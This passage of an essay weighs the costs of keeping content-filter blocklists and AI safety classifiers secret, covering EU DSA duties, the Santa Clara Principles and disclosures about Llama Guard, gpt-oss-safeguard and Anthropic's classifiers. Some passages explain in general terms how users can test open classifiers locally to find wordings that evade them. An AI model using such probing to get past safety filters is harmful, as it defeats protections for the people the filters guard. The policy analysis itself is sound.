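Whatever protection a secret list gives, it mostly disadvantages people who aren't trying to get around the filter. They include companies that build on the filter without knowing what it covers, users whose harmless content it blocks, and outsiders who want to know whether it treats people fairly. In the EU, at least, the law now requires operators to disclose some parts of their filters, and AI developers differ widely in what else they disclose.

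### What a hidden list costs

A company that builds on someone else's filter needs to know what the filter misses before adding its own protection. Stable Diffusion's filter ignored violence, which an app developer could have learned in a minute if the filter's 17 concepts had been published as readable phrases. The developer could also have tested the filter, but testing reveals only the gaps they think to look for.

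A blocked user needs less information than the developer does. Suppose the marketplace refuses the gardener's listing for salad rocket and tells him only that it breaks the rules. He may think the problem is the photograph or the price. If the notice says that the software classified his seedlings as fireworks, he can see the mistake and complain about it without knowing the word list or the threshold. The Copilot users who found that the word "gender" stopped the assistant from working got less explanation than that.

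Secrecy can also make a filter's record look better than it is. Suppose the marketplace wrongly refuses 300 plant listings a month. If its notices name the suspected offence, perhaps half the gardeners complain, and staff reverse 150 decisions. If its notices give no reason, perhaps one in ten complains, and staff reverse 30. The filter makes the same errors in both cases, but reversals fall by 80%. The share of complaints that succeed is not a reliable measure of the error rate either, because people with a strong case are more likely to complain. To learn its real error rate, an operator has to have people check a random sample of decisions, as Facebook did with accounts to measure DEC.

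The German copyright blocklist provides one of the few measurements of how much outsiders can help correct a list. A third of the domains that outsiders checked in August 2024 no longer led to pirated material, and internet providers unblocked nearly all of these after the press reported it. Copyright holders were already supposed to look out for such domains, so the official procedure had apparently missed them.

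Individual complaints are a poor way to discover political blocking, because each user sees only his own refusals. A programmer who is blocked for using "Israel" or "Palestine" may conclude that Copilot's filter is politically biased, while someone who has the list can see that it contains both words. But a list doesn't reveal every bias. Stable Diffusion's filter blocked harmless pictures of Donald Trump although he wasn't on its list, and the researchers discovered this by testing pictures. For a trained classifier, error rates for different groups of users are probably more informative than the concept list.

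### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on how online services deal with illegal and unwanted content. In the text the Council of the EU published, the duties depend on a service's type and size. Every intermediary service, from internet providers to social networks, must explain in its terms and conditions how it restricts users' content. The explanation must cover the "policies, procedures, measures and tools" it uses for moderation, including algorithms and human review. All but small companies must also publish a yearly report describing their automated tools, the tools' exact purposes, indicators of their accuracy and possible error rate, and any safeguards.

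Neither duty mentions thresholds or lists of blocked words. The marketplace could probably comply by writing that software compares each listing with descriptions of banned goods, that staff check uncertain cases, and that the software wrongly refuses about 2% of harmless listings.

Article 17 also requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to send the user a statement of reasons when they remove or demote content or suspend an account. The statement must identify the rule, explain why the content breaks it, give the facts behind the decision and disclose any use of automated tools, all precisely enough for the user to contest the decision. "Our software classified this as a firework, which rule 12 forbids" would seem to meet these requirements without revealing the word that triggered the refusal or the score.

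Article 17 makes it hard for the marketplace to conceal a block by showing the seller his listing as live while hiding it from every buyer. Hiding a listing restricts its visibility, so the marketplace must give him a statement no later than the day it hides the listing. The marketplace could still wait a week before acting, because it restricts nothing during that week, but it has to handle users' reports of illegal goods in a timely manner.

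The law makes an exception for "deceptive high-volume commercial content", which presumably covers most spam. The exception is sensible because someone who sends thousands of messages can learn a great deal from thousands of explanations. It might also cover two hundred sellers who flood the site with disguised listings, though it wouldn't cover one man with a box of rockets.

Online platforms, which also spread their users' content to the public, must accept complaints free of charge for at least six months after a decision. They can't decide these complaints by software alone, so a person has to look at the gardener's seedlings. If he is still dissatisfied, he can go to a certified dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide. The platform doesn't have to accept the result, but it pays the body's fees if he wins. Small platforms are exempt from these duties too.

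The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that a tenth of the EU's population visits every month. Peers (2026) explains in *Digital Services Act* that these services must assess the risks they create, explain their algorithms to regulators, pay for independent audits and give researchers access to data. The auditors have access to all relevant data and premises. Researchers must apply through a national regulator, belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and show that they can keep the data secure. They may study only systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to human rights, and companies' measures against those risks. A researcher who suspects that a filter silences one group of users could plausibly request its concept list on these grounds.

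A company can object to this access to protect its security or trade secrets, but it has no veto. Under Article 40 of the Council of the EU's text, it has 15 days to object that a request would create "significant vulnerabilities" in its service's security or in the protection of confidential information. It must then propose another way to supply suitable data, and the regulator decides. For instance, the marketplace could keep its word list secret but let the researcher run a million test listings through the filter on the marketplace's own computers. Auditors must keep what they learn confidential, and companies can remove confidential information from the published version of the audit report.

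### The Santa Clara Principles

*The Santa Clara Principles*, which Doctorow urged companies to adopt, have no legal force. Fourteen organisations, including Access Now and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, developed the second edition in 2020 and 2021. It calls for companies to publish some things that the DSA doesn't require, including detailed examples of what they allow and forbid and the "key criteria" that their automated processes use. The Principles don't define "key criteria", which could mean the headings of a concept list or only a sentence or two about how the software works.

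They also ask for accuracy figures broken down by language and type of content, which could expose a bias that doesn't show in an overall figure. If a tenth of all listings are in one language and the rest are in English, a filter that is wrong about 11% of the time in the first language and 1% in English has an overall error rate of only 2%.

Under the Principles, notices to users should state which clause the content broke and how the company detected it. But companies can make exceptions, such as for spam, phishing and malware, if they state them in their rules. So even campaigners for openness accept that some senders need not get an explanation.

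By the second edition, twelve major companies had endorsed the Principles, including Meta, Google and GitHub. Endorsement evidently doesn't commit a whole company to openness, since GitHub's Copilot had an undocumented word list, though the Principles cover what users post, not what a coding assistant suggests.

The table compares what the two documents cover. Its entries on concept lists, thresholds and weights are partly interpretation, because neither document mentions them by name.

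| Part of the filter | DSA: public or sent to the user | DSA: regulators, auditors or vetted researchers, for very large services | Santa Clara Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written policy | yes, in the terms and conditions | yes | yes, with detailed examples |
| Detection method | general description | design, logic and testing | "key criteria" |
| Concept list | no explicit duty | possibly, on request | perhaps its headings |
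| Thresholds and weights | no explicit duty | possibly, on request | no explicit request |
| Error rate | yes, once a year | underlying data | yes, including differences by language and content type |
| Reason for a single block | yes, except for bulk deceptive advertising | yes | yes, except where the company's rules exclude it |

### The law in practice in 2026

Researchers have had trouble getting even data that contains no secrets. In December 2025 the European Commission fined the social network X €120 million in its first such decision under the DSA, partly because X had made it too hard for researchers to use its public data. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, writes that none of the applicants to X in a public tracker had received direct access. The tracker relies on correspondence that researchers choose to share, so it may overrepresent bad experiences. In July 2026 the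 Commission accepted X's promise to provide the data free of charge, screen applicants faster and stop forbidding eligible researchers from scraping public posts. According to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*, the board of national regulators had considered the overall plan insufficient.

Access to non-public data, which would include a concept list, has moved more slowly. Most very large services have their EU base in Ireland, so most requests go through the Irish regulator. It issued guidance in February 2026. When the law firm Matheson later wrote *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, the regulator hadn't yet ordered any company to share such data and had reportedly rejected one application. Matheson expected the first order before long, but thought that judging a company's concerns about confidentiality and security would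 be complicated. A researcher who asks for a filter's list may therefore face a long argument.

Users have also had practical problems exercising their right to complain. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that people appealing against decisions on Facebook and Instagram couldn't explain why they disagreed or supply evidence, so a low rate of successful appeals would have been weak evidence that the decisions were right. In November 2026 the Commission announced in *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content* that Meta had made binding commitments, with four months to carry them out. Meta will add a text box and let users attach up to three files, as The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports. It will also reduce the number of clicks needed to reach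 the form for reporting illegal content to two, from between 11 and 20. Operators learn about wrongful blocks and missed content from complaints and reports, so a cumbersome form can hide a filter's faults almost as well as a secret list.

Audits are now routine, but it is less clear how much they reveal about filters. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes the published reports as long, legalistic and hard to understand, and notes that they don't address whether companies keep users safe. Auditors can still be tough on the companies that pay them. FTI Consulting rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running, after rejecting its reasons for not checking every visitor's age. The repeat finding also shows that a bad report doesn't by itself force a company to change.

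The DSA has also begun to apply to AI models. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. According to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*, this is a first for an AI assistant. The extra duties start around the end of the year. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ChatGPT's search function will be subject to risk assessments, audits, data access and transparency reports. They expect many questions to remain open until the Commission has supervised the service for some months.

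It is unclear how far the rules apply to a safety classifier that also screens conversations unrelated to search, and whether users can demand reasons when the classifier blocks their questions. The duty to give reasons applies to hosting services, and the Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine, so the designation alone probably doesn't give users that right.

### What AI developers disclose

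Meta has been unusually open about Llama Guard, its family of safety classifiers, publishing the weights along with the names and definitions of the hazard categories. The 2025 version has 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate, defamation and elections. Developers who adopt it can see what it covers and test how well it detects each category. But attackers can also run the model on their own computers and try as many wordings as they like.

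OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a classifier with public weights. A developer gives it a written policy and a piece of content, and it returns a judgement and its reasoning. The marketplace could write a rule against fireworks that makes an exception for salad rocket, and revise it without retraining the classifier. OpenAI released the model to get feedback from other researchers. Vinay Rao of ROOST, an organisation for open safety tools that helped with the release, gave a broader reason: "Organizations deserve to freely study, modify and use critical safety technologies."

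An operator that uses this classifier can keep its policy private while everyone knows the design, which is roughly the arrangement Kerckhoffs wanted. But a policy is much easier to guess than a key. The seller can download the model, write his own rule against fireworks and test his listings against it. His rule doesn't have to match the marketplace's exactly, as long as listings that pass his often pass the marketplace's too. OpenAI gives no figures on how often they would.

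The marketplace also has to choose whether to disclose the classifier's reasoning. Its staff can use the reasoning to find mistakes in their policy. If they also sent it to everyone whose listing they refuse, it would give the gardener a very good explanation of the refusal, but it would also help the fireworks seller get around the filter.

OpenAI also says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples can still perform better than one that reasons from a written policy, and that the reasoning takes more time and computing power. An operator with no wish to keep its rules secret may therefore still prefer a less transparent classifier because it works better.

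OpenAI has disclosed less about the filters on its own products. Its announcement says that, in subjects such as biology, a small, fast classifier picks out relevant content and a tool named Safety Reasoner then checks it against "a detailed taxonomy", which the announcement doesn't reproduce. The GPT-5 system card, OpenAI's August 2025 report on the model's tests and safeguards, describes the same two stages but doesn't give the thresholds or the full instructions for the second stage. OpenAI also tested gpt-oss-safeguard partly with its internal policies, so outsiders who repeat the tests with their own policies may get different results.

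Anthropic published a complete constitution on chemical weapons but withheld other details of its Constitutional Classifiers for security reasons. Readers can check the constitution for missing subjects, but they can't run the classifier on their own computers to test wordings, as they can with Meta's Llama Guard. Anthropic's choice seems better suited to making a dangerous subject hard to reach, while Meta's seems better suited to letting other developers build and check their own filters.

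### Between secrecy and publication

An operator can often avoid much of the harm of secrecy by hiding only what honest people don't need to know. The gardener needs to know that the marketplace forbids fireworks, but he has no use for the filter's threshold of 0.80. Hiding the threshold barely affects him, but it also does little to protect the marketplace, because the seller only needs a listing that passes. Outsiders can judge whether the threshold is too strict from the share of harmless listings it blocks.

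A bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws, can replace some of the criticism that secrecy discourages. Anthropic's programme paid for forbidden answers that got past the classifiers, but not for reports of harmless requests that the classifiers blocked. A marketplace could also pay a small reward for each report of a harmless item that its filter refused. A gardener whose seedlings were refused might then report the mistake, and the marketplace wouldn't have to publish any of its list.

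Another compromise is to let people check one entry at a time, as Italy's regulator does for its piracy filter. This works for web addresses because each has an owner with a reason to check it. A word like "rocket" has no owner, and a service that looked up words one at a time would make it easy for people trying to evade the filter to find out which words are on the list.

Under graded access, people get more detail if they can show who they are and why they need it. In October 2025, *Science* published a study by a team that included Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. The team had found that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past the software that companies use to screen DNA orders, and it worked with the software's developers on upgrades before publishing. Anyone can read the general findings, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a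 non-profit, controls access to the sensitive data and code, which it sorts into tiers by how dangerous they are. Applicants have to give their identity, employer and purpose. Experts review each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement also allows for releasing material once the danger has passed.

This suits DNA screening because relatively few people need the details, and IBBIS can check who they are. It suits the marketplace less well because its gardeners are numerous and anonymous, and each may need the list only once.

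Each additional person with a copy also makes a leak more likely. If every approved reader has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material in a given year, the chance of at least one leak among ten readers is

$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 10\%$$

and among a hundred it is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

These leaks can be accidental. The German copyright list became public because of a provider's configuration error. An operator can lower the risk by letting researchers test the filter on its own computers, where they can't take the list away. It can also add a few harmless decoys to each copy, different for each reader, so that it can trace a leak. The decoys may discourage carelessness, but they don't protect the list once it is out.

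### Lists that are dangerous to publish

Publishing some lists would do harm even if secrecy did nothing to prevent evasion. Examples include the IWF's list of web addresses and a list of newly discovered biological threats. Similarly, if a forum uses a stored list of its members' home addresses to stop users from posting them, publishing the list would reveal the addresses the filter is meant to protect.

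In each of these cases, the list is useful to someone who never encounters the filter. The marketplace's "fireworks" and "explosives" and Llama Guard's hazard categories aren't useful in that way. Stable Diffusion's 17 phrases might offend some readers, but they don't enable anyone to do anything. An operator can ask whether its own list would be useful to someone who never encounters the filter before claiming that the contents are too dangerous to disclose.

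Even when a list's entries are dangerous to publish, this can justify keeping only the entries secret, not the operator's error rates or appeal procedure. The IWF, for instance, keeps its addresses confidential but discloses its criteria and how to appeal.

The DSA doesn't address this kind of danger very clearly. A company can object to a researcher's request if it threatens the security of the company's own service, but a leaked directory mostly endangers other people. The company would probably have to argue that the list is confidential information. It could also ask the regulator to insist on strict data security, which the law already requires of researchers.

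Wrongly publishing a list is harder to reverse than wrongly keeping it secret. Once copies of the BPjM's list had spread, the agency couldn't get them back, while an agency that keeps a list secret can still publish it later. When the danger is uncertain, this is a reason to withhold the entries at first and review the decision at a fixed date. But the delay harms the owners of wrongly blocked sites, so a longer delay needs a better justification.

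Outsiders have difficulty checking whether a list is really dangerous because they can't see it. The BPjM and its critics may each have been right about different entries on its list, but outsiders couldn't tell until it leaked.

An independent inspector with legal permission to see the entries could have found this out without a leak. If 5% of a list's entries are unjustified, a random sample of 100 will include at least one of them about 99% of the time. If only one entry in a thousand is unjustified, the chance falls to about 10%. On a list the size of the IWF's, one in a thousand would be about seven addresses. The owners of those addresses are much more likely than an inspector to notice the mistake, provided that visitors see a notice about the block and not an ordinary error message.
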